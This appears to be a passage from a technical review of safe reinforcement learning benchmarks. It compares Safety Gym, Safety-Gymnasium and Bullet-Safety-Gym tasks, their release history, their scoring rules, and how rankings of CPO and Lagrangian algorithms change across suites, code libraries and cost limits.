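If both sets of thresholds came from the same procedure, their differences confirm that a threshold taken from a trained agent depends heavily on how well the agent learned. A humanoid running at 2 metres per second counts as safe in the first version but unsafe in the second. The developers raised the version number, so a careful reader can tell the two apart, whereas the maintainers of some earlier copies changed tasks without doing so.

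### New robots, cameras and hands

Ji and colleagues added two robots to the navigation tasks. Racecar steers like a real car, with a policy that sets the speed of the rear wheels and turns the front wheels by up to 45° to either side. It therefore can't turn on the spot, unlike Car, which drives its two wheels separately. The other robot, Ant, has body sensors that supply 40 numbers, compared with 12 for Point.

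Several new tasks are meant for agents that see through a camera, which can provide colour alone or colour with depth. In BuildingGoal, the robot has to reach marked positions on a construction site while avoiding dangerous areas and, at the highest level, exhaust fans. In FormulaOne, the robot starts from one of seven checkpoints on a racetrack and must avoid barriers and fences.

Camera input gives the robot less help than pseudo-lidar. One object can hide another, and the robot has to tell a fuel drum from a box by its appearance. A forward-facing camera also shows nothing behind the robot. These tasks are closer to what a real robot faces, but failures are harder to interpret, because they may come from misjudging the danger or from not recognising it.

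In most of the multi-agent tasks, several policies share one body. One version of the ant, for example, has two policies that control four joints each. All the policies receive the same reward, but each can have its own costs and limits. The speed limit applies to the whole body, so one policy can't guarantee that the body stays under it if the others push too hard. Another task, MultiGoal, uses separate robots.

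The hand tasks run on Isaac Gym, an engine that simulates many copies of a task at once on a graphics card. In one of them, a ball drops near a robotic right hand, which has to catch it and throw it to the left hand. The policy receives 398 numbers and controls 40 joints. Its reward is

reward = exp(−0.2 × (α·d_p + d_r))

where d_p is the distance between the ball and its target position, d_r is the difference in their orientation, and α sets how much position counts relative to orientation. The reward is 1 when the ball is exactly in place and falls towards 0 as the errors grow.

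The cost depends on the right forefinger. In the simpler version, one joint can swing 20° to either side, and every step at which it bends more than 10° incurs a cost of 1. The stricter version limits three joints of the finger and gives a cost of 1 if any of them is out of range. Because the danger is part of the robot, a policy can't steer around it as it could a bomb or a hazard, and has to learn to throw with a finger that bends less. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the suite still lacks constraints about people working alongside robots, the use that Kovač and Farkaš had in mind.

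### Why an old PointGoal1 score is not a new one

PointGoal1 has the same goal, hazards and cost rule in both suites, but the robot moves differently. Ji and colleagues changed the physical parameters of Point and Car because both robots oscillated too much. They don't list the old and new values, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

Even a small change in movement can affect both scores. If Point's speed rises from 2 to 2.2 centimetres per step, it covers 10% more ground in an episode and can reach more goals. The extra speed alone may leave the cost about the same, because the robot crosses more hazards but spends fewer steps in each. But a robot that oscillates less may also enter hazards less often. Avoiding one unsafe step per episode would lower a policy's average cost from 26 to the limit of 25.

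The new version of MuJoCo may change the scores further. This probably matters most in Push, where the robot has to keep a box moving in the right direction, and least for hazards, which have no physical effect.

Running an old policy in the new suite would not settle the matter either. The observation in PointGoal1 still has 60 numbers, so the network might accept it without an error. But Ji and colleagues also changed how the code combines sensor readings into one list. If the order is different, the policy could receive a lidar reading in an input that used to hold an acceleration, and drive badly for a reason unrelated to the task.

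Testing whether the two suites are equivalent would need two steps. Researchers could first place the robot and obstacles in the same positions in both suites and check that the reward and cost rules give the same numbers. They could then train the same algorithm many times in each suite, with the same code and settings, and compare the results. The Safety-Gymnasium paper contains no such test. It compares its own code for several algorithms with older code, including OpenAI's, which shows whether the algorithms match but doesn't test the equivalence of the tasks.

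The published scores allow only a rough comparison, and listing them in one table would be seriously misleading. OpenAI's reference file for Safety Gym gives PPO a reward of 3.114 and a cost of 47.8 in PointPush1. For the task of the same name in Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues report a PPO reward of 0.82, about a quarter of the earlier figure, and a cost of 57.8. The task itself may not be the cause, because the PPO code also changed and training may have been shorter.

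The names are easy to confuse. The old environment is `Safexp-PointGoal1-v0` and the new one is `SafetyPointGoal1-v0`. Both have the same version number, and papers often shorten both names to PointGoal1.

### Releases and upkeep

Most of the suite's growth came within a few months. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* lists what each version added:

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
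| 0.1.0 | First stable release |
| 0.2.0 | New thresholds in the speed-limit tasks |
| 0.3.0 | Converters to and from the standard interface |
| 0.4.0 | Doggo |
| 1.0.0 | Camera, multi-agent and Isaac Gym tasks |
| 1.1.0 | FormulaOne and more detailed construction sites |
| 1.2.0 | A mobile robot with an arm, and new multi-agent tasks |

The earliest versions of Safety-Gymnasium lacked Doggo, one of Safety Gym's robots, so results from those versions cannot cover the full set. The latest packaged release from Ji and colleagues is version 1.2.1, dated 24 August 2023.

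Development has been slow since then. When Ecosyste.ms checked Ji and colleagues' repository, the last upload was more than a year old. Users had opened nine issues in the year before the check, and apparently none had been closed. A copy of GitHub's topic page *safe policy optimization* shows an update on 4 December 2025, but not what changed.

Safety-Gymnasium is also developing the kind of dependency problem it was meant to solve. Ji and colleagues criticise Safety Gym for neglecting its dependencies, citing errors caused by an old version of NumPy. But their own list of requirements names exact versions of other packages, including MuJoCo 2.3.0 and Gymnasium 0.26.3. That list may be out of date, since the suite's notes for version 0.3.0 mention a move to Gymnasium 0.28.1. Gymnasium itself reached version 1.2.0 on 27 June 2025, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

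Fixed versions give everyone who installs the suite the same physics engine, so scores from different years are more likely to be comparable. But they also keep users from the newer MuJoCo features that Ji and colleagues give as a reason for dropping mujoco-py. The speed-limit tasks, for example, use version 4 of Gymnasium's standard robots. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes a later version that lets users load a different robot model by naming its file.

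Python support is the more pressing problem. The conflict with Python 3.11 limits users to 3.10 or earlier, and security fixes for 3.10 are scheduled to end in October 2026. According to the instructions, the conflict comes from a single package, pygame, so the fix is probably not difficult, but someone has to make and test it.

According to the instructions, users should also download the newest camera and Isaac Gym tasks from GitHub, because the files were too large for the usual package site. Package download counts therefore miss some users. Ecosyste.ms recorded 718 downloads of Safety-Gymnasium in a month, fewer than the roughly 300 a week for Bullet-Safety-Gym, but the counts come from different dates and may include automated downloads.

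### A rewrite for graphics cards

Safety-Gymnasium's hand tasks run on a graphics card, but its navigation tasks use ordinary MuJoCo. The mjx-safety-gym package is meant for training agents on thousands of copies of a navigation task at once. Its version is written in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing, so that a whole training run can stay on the card.

So far the project covers very little of Safety Gym. According to PyPI, version 0.1.6 has one environment, a simple task of driving to a goal. It also includes untested code for camera images. The project has no Button or Push task yet, so it can't replace either suite for a full comparison of algorithms.

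mjx-safety-gym also needs Python 3.11 or later, which Safety-Gymnasium does not support, so a researcher comparing the two versions of the goal task would have to install them separately. The comparison would be worth making because the rewrite has its own lidar and collision code, and small differences there could change the scores. Until someone makes it, a result from mjx-safety-gym is best treated as coming from a third version of the task.

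### Continued use

Researchers still use Safety-Gymnasium despite its slow maintenance. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports reference results on the suite's speed-limit tasks, so people who check their code against that library are likely to run those tasks too. Spoor and colleagues tested Lagrangian methods on eight of the suite's tasks in 2025, and *SB-TRPO* aimed for near-zero cost on it. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* reported results on the suite in June 2026. Other researchers use it indirectly through DSRL, which contains recorded episodes from its tasks.

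## How algorithm rankings changed from suite to suite

In 2017, CPO kept its cost near the limit throughout training, while PDO, a Lagrangian method, often overshot. Safety Gym's baseline experiments in 2019 ranked Lagrangian methods above CPO, and later suites made the ranking less clear. Part of the disagreement arises because the suites score algorithms differently.

### Two ways to score a training run

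For each run in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues record the average reward per episode at the end of training (the return), the average cost per episode at that point, and the cost rate. The cost rate is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Episodes have 1,000 steps, so a run that averages exactly the limit of 25 per episode over training has a cost rate of 0.025.

To average over tasks, they compare each number with what ordinary PPO reached in the same task:

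normalised return = return / PPO's return

normalised violation = max(0, cost − d) / (PPO's cost − d)

normalised cost rate = cost rate / PPO's cost rate

A violation of 0 means that the policy meets the limit d, and 1 means that it exceeds the limit by as much as PPO did. The same overrun therefore gives a smaller violation in tasks where PPO's cost is higher. In PointPush1, where d is 25 and PPO's reference cost is 47.8, a policy with a cost of 30 has a violation of 5/22.8, or 0.22. In a task where PPO's cost is 250, the same five extra unsafe steps give a violation of 0.02.

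Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the cost limit below any agent that meets it. Between two agents that meet it, one is better only if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and does at least as well on the other measure. The cost rate includes all cost, even cost below the limit, because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. They concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

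In Bullet-Safety-Gym, Gronauer judges only the final policy and ignores the cost incurred during training. The training algorithm adds random noise to each action to make the agent try new things. Gronauer steadily reduces this noise to zero and tests the policy without it, whereas Safety Gym's final scores come from the last training episodes, which still include the noise.

Consider two invented runs with a limit of 25:

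| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode, first half of training | 60 | 24 |
| Cost per episode, second half of training | 28 | 24 |
| Cost rate | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Cost per episode with noise off | 24 | 22 |
| Return, with or without noise | 18 | 15 |

In Safety Gym, run B ranks higher because run A ends training with a cost of 28, which is over the limit. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, both runs meet the limit, and run A ranks higher because it has the higher return. If run A's cost had settled at 24 with the noise on, Safety Gym's rule would not have ranked either run above the other, because A has the higher return and B has the lower cost rate.

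### The reversal in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues trained each of five algorithms three times on each of the 18 constrained tasks, with a constraint limit of 25. Runs with the Point and Car robots lasted 10 million steps, and runs with Doggo lasted 100 million.

| | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
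| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method but broke the limit in almost every task, so it ranks below both. Ranking by cost rate gives the same order, so the reversal isn't due to looking only at the end of training. Ray and colleagues write that their result contradicts the 2017 result.

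The averages hide large differences between robots:

| | CPO: return | CPO: violation | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

With Doggo, CPO exceeded the cost limit by more than PPO did, although PPO ignores cost. TRPO-Lagrangian met or nearly met the limit, but its return was only about 5% of PPO's.

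Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's overshoot to approximation errors, which they think matter more because the tasks are harder. Achiam gives the same explanation in a later thesis. The Doggo results fit this explanation, but the difficulty of walking cannot be the only cause, because CPO also overshot with Point, which is easy to steer, and in 2017 it had kept an ant and a humanoid near their limits.

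The normalised scores are a poor guide to difficulty here because they are relative to PPO's cost, which also rises at level 2. CPO's violation fell from 0.757 at level 1 to 0.428 at the more crowded level 2. But if PPO's cost were 60 in a level 1 task and 200 in a level 2 task, those violations would mean about 26 and 75 unsafe steps above the limit.

Noisier data may have contributed to the change in rankings. Safety Gym redraws the layout for every episode, so cost varies by chance, and each update for Point and Car used only 30 episodes, compared with about 200 full episodes for the 2017 ant. The noise may hurt CPO more than Lagrangian methods, because a Lagrangian multiplier averages out some of the error over many batches. Nobody has tested this by changing the batch size alone.

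The Safety Gym experiments also left out cost shaping. CPO nearly met its limit without shaping in 2017, so this omission cannot explain the large overruns in Safety Gym unless shaping matters far more in the new tasks.

Tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation. Ray and colleagues tuned each algorithm by hand and warned that the scores do not show the best each could do. Achiam later said that reported differences in deep learning often come from "subtle and undeclared differences in tuning".

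### A fairer search in Bullet-Safety-Gym

For each of the suite's 16 tasks, Gronauer tuned four constrained algorithms by trying nine combinations of settings per algorithm, with four training runs for each combination. An algorithm's score on a task is the best average return among its combinations that met the limit. This slightly inflates every algorithm's score, because a combination that met the limit by luck can be selected, and Gronauer did not retest the selected combinations on fresh runs.

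TRPO-Lagrangian came first in 10 of the 16 tasks, including two ties to two decimal places. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the limit in 13 tasks. CPO exceeded it by 21% in Drone's Reach task, 5% in Ball's Run task and 2% in Car's Run task. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by 60% in Drone's Run task, 35% in Car's Gather task and 9% in Ball's Gather task.

The Lagrangian methods led in this suite because they earned more reward. In the four Circle tasks, CPO used almost all of its cost limit but earned only 33% to 72% of unconstrained TRPO's reward, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 74% to 96%.

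PDO was among the four. By Gronauer's rule, it beat CPO in eight tasks, including three of the four Circle tasks, lost in four and tied in two. Both broke the limit in the other two. The objection to PDO in 2017 was that it swung during training, which a test of the final policy cannot detect, so these results conflict with the 2017 ones less than they seem to. PDO did badly in Run, where cost rises sharply after a few updates. Its final cost there was 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit with Ball, Car and Drone.

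Gronauer attributes CPO's better behaviour to the shrinking noise, and notes that CPO didn't need cost shaping. But CPO's settings were also different. Gronauer searched over trust regions between 0.0001 and 0.001, at most a tenth of the size used in 2017, and smaller steps make CPO's approximations more accurate. The search also covered three ways of weighting future costs, the same setting that Achiam and colleagues had needed to adjust in 2017. No run changed only the noise, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of these settings.

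No combination of settings worked in every task. The choice of optimiser for the multiplier also mattered. Adam, a popular optimiser, made TRPO-Lagrangian's cost oscillate more than plain gradient descent did. Gronauer concludes that a comparison at a single default setting can mislead, and recommends testing new algorithms over a whole grid of settings.

### One algorithm, three programs

Ji and colleagues released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, together with Safety-Gymnasium. To check the library, they compared their versions of several algorithms with OpenAI's original code and Gronauer's RL-Safety-Algorithms. They do not name the suite used for this check, but it included speed-limit tasks, which Safety Gym lacks, so the older programs must have run at least partly in Safety-Gymnasium.

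The scores below are costs divided by the limit of 25, so anything above 1 is a violation:

| | CPO: SafePO | CPO: OpenAI | CPO: Gronauer | TRPO-Lagrangian: SafePO | TRPO-Lagrangian: OpenAI | TRPO-Lagrangian: Gronauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 1.75 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.63 | 2.49 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| PointButton1 | 1.61 | 3.01 | 3.25 | 1.29 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
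| PointGoal1 | 1.10 | 1.99 | 2.05 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

In CarButton1, CPO took about 44, 91 or 82 unsafe steps per episode, depending on the library. But its ranking against TRPO-Lagrangian did not change with the library in any of the four tasks. CPO exceeded the cost limit in all 12 cases, and its cost was always higher than that of TRPO-Lagrangian from the same library.

The columns for Gronauer's code are especially informative because the same library had kept CPO within most of its limits in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Those good results therefore depended on the tasks, the settings or both. Ji and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the search for settings.

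Chance accounts for some of the spread. OmniSafe, a related library whose developers include Ji, reports a CPO cost of 37.9 in CarButton1, with a standard deviation of 27.4. SafePO's 44 is well within one standard deviation of that average, while OpenAI's 91 is almost two above it. But OmniSafe is not a fully independent check on SafePO. For CPO in CarGoal2, OmniSafe gives a reward of 3.56 and a cost of 32.66, and SafePO gives 3.55 and 32.63, which is close enough to suggest shared code or even shared runs.

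In speed-limit tasks, the choice of implementation can affect reward just as strongly. With the humanoid, CPO earned 71% of PPO's reward in SafePO, 36% in RL-Safety-Algorithms and 5% in OpenAI's code. All three met the limit, but the agent trained with OpenAI's code had probably barely learned to run.

### The nine tasks in both suites

Safety-Gymnasium contains ports of all nine level 1 tasks from Safety Gym. Applying Safety Gym's formulas to SafePO's average scores puts both sets of results on one scale:

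| | Return: Safety Gym | Return: SafePO | Violation: Safety Gym | Violation: SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The SafePO violations are somewhat too low because this calculation averages the runs before comparing them with the limit. Two runs with costs of 15 and 35 average 25 and count as no violation, although one broke the limit. The averaging is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.76 to 0.08.

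TRPO-Lagrangian scored almost the same in both suites, while CPO became much safer but its return fell. The port seems to have contributed little to CPO's change. On the four tasks in the table of rival programs, the same calculation gives CPO a violation of 0.69 with OpenAI's code and 0.18 with SafePO. If both programs ran in the same suite, the difference must come from the code and its settings. SafePO's CPO was safer partly because it did less, with an average return of 0.44 on those four tasks, compared with 0.70 for OpenAI's version.

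PPO-Lagrangian's violation in SafePO is slightly higher than CPO's, which would have been hard to predict from the Safety Gym results. All of it comes from the three Point tasks.

### Circle, navigation and speed limits

Ji and colleagues' published scores let us count how often each algorithm met the limit in three groups of tasks. The navigation and Circle tasks here are all level 1.

| | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
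|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (5 tasks) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Goal, Button and Push (15 tasks) | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Speed limits (6 tasks) | 6 | 4 | 5 |

CPO's record ranges from one task in five to six in six, with the same library and limit. This is the best available evidence that the task itself matters. It supports the view that CPO struggles with particular kinds of task, though the Circle result does not fit a simple division between old easy tasks and new hard ones.

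Circle has now produced three different results. CPO did better in 2017, TRPO-Lagrangian did better in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and neither was clearly better in Safety-Gymnasium. There, CPO earned about the same reward as TRPO-Lagrangian with Racecar at well under half the cost, but much less reward with Ant at almost the same cost.

PPO-Lagrangian's three successes in Circle may be partly due to shorter episodes. In PointCircle1, it scored 47 while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian scored about 92, and the gap in CarCircle1 is similar. The results probably mix episode lengths, and if that explains the gap, PPO-Lagrangian also had only half as much time to incur cost.

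In the speed-limit tasks, Ji and colleagues call the differences in reward between algorithms negligible. They also write that every constrained algorithm met the limit, but their scores include exceptions. The largest is TRPO-Lagrangian with the humanoid, whose cost was 2.38 times the limit. OmniSafe reports almost the same average cost for that pairing, 59.6, with a standard deviation of 117.4. Five runs would produce those figures if four had almost no cost and one had a cost of nearly 300, so a single failed run may have put the algorithm over the limit.

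Ji and colleagues also found that during training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was far above or far below the limit more often than CPO's. Achiam and colleagues had found the same weakness in PDO in 2017. That observation has held up better than the conclusion that CPO is the safer algorithm.

### Changing the limit

A limit of 25 is a convention, and some researchers have changed it to suit the task. In experiments with the damped Lagrangian method, Achiam kept 25 for PointGoal1 but allowed 50 in CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 and 200 in DoggoButton1. A limit of 200 allows Doggo to be unsafe for a fifth of every episode. Doggo earned substantial reward under these looser limits, but the results do not show that it could do so under a limit of 25.

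The thesis also measures safety during training by adding up only the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, had argued against such measures because cost below the limit is still harm. By the thesis's measure, damping reduced violations over a wide range of multiplier learning rates. This makes the method easier to tune, an advantage that a table of best scores does not show.

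Other papers use a stricter limit than 25. *SB-TRPO*, for example, sets it to 0, and an algorithm that ranks high at 25 may not rank high at that limit.

### What an average cost can hide

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) questions the use of average cost. Its algorithm, UCP, penalises only the part of an episode's cost above a chosen budget, so a low-cost episode can no longer make up for a high-cost one. The policy also receives a running total of the cost, so it can become more careful as its budget runs out.

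They trained UCP and simpler variants five times each and tested every policy for 1,000 episodes. In CarGoal1, with a budget of 25, they found:

| | Return | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian variant | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48.1 |
| UCP with a limit on average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46.0 |
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31.4 |
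| UCP trained for one budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

All four algorithms meet the usual limit, and the usual rule ranks the plain Lagrangian variant first because it earns the most reward. But almost a third of its episodes exceed the budget, typically by a wide margin, so a designer who cares about the worst episodes would prefer one of the last two.

The plain variant's score is also a reason to doubt older rankings. In OmniSafe's results for CarGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian has a reward of 27.0 at a cost of 26.8, and unconstrained TRPO has a reward of 36.6 at a cost of 55.6. The plain variant matches unconstrained TRPO's reward at about a third of its cost. It differs mainly in its underlying learner, a version of soft actor-critic that estimates the whole range of possible outcomes. Much of the reward that earlier constrained agents lost in this task was therefore probably due to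 weak learning and not to the constraint. A comparison between CPO and a Lagrangian method built on a different learner is thus partly a comparison of the learners.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that UCP matched or beat their chosen baselines in all six speed-limit tasks and beat them by a large margin in 16 navigation tasks. They first retuned the baselines, which improved several, so some published scores had been too low. UCP also had an advantage because its budget can change after training, and they allowed themselves to pick the best budget for a task.

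The speed-limit tasks no longer separate good algorithms well. UCP's gains were small, and on most of these tasks changing the budget had little effect on reward, so the constraint hardly limits a capable agent. CarGoal1 may also be close to its ceiling. CarGoal2 still has much room for improvement. UCP earned a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2, while OmniSafe's unconstrained PPO earned 29.9 at a cost of 194.

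Two policies with the same total cost could also pose quite different dangers, because the total combines different types of violation. A version of UCP with a separate budget for each type earned 14.2 in CarGoal2 at a total cost of 12.5. Hazards contributed 6.6, moving vases 5.9 and touching vases 0.8.

Some algorithms meet the cost limit by design without behaving safely. Two methods in OmniSafe's results end an episode when its cost reaches the limit. In CarButton1, both have an average cost of exactly 25.00 with no spread, so every test episode apparently ran until it reached the limit. Both still count as meeting it, and their rewards of 4.5 and 4.3 are the highest of any constrained algorithm in that task. Ending an episode works as a safety measure only if a real robot can also stop at that moment without causing further harm.
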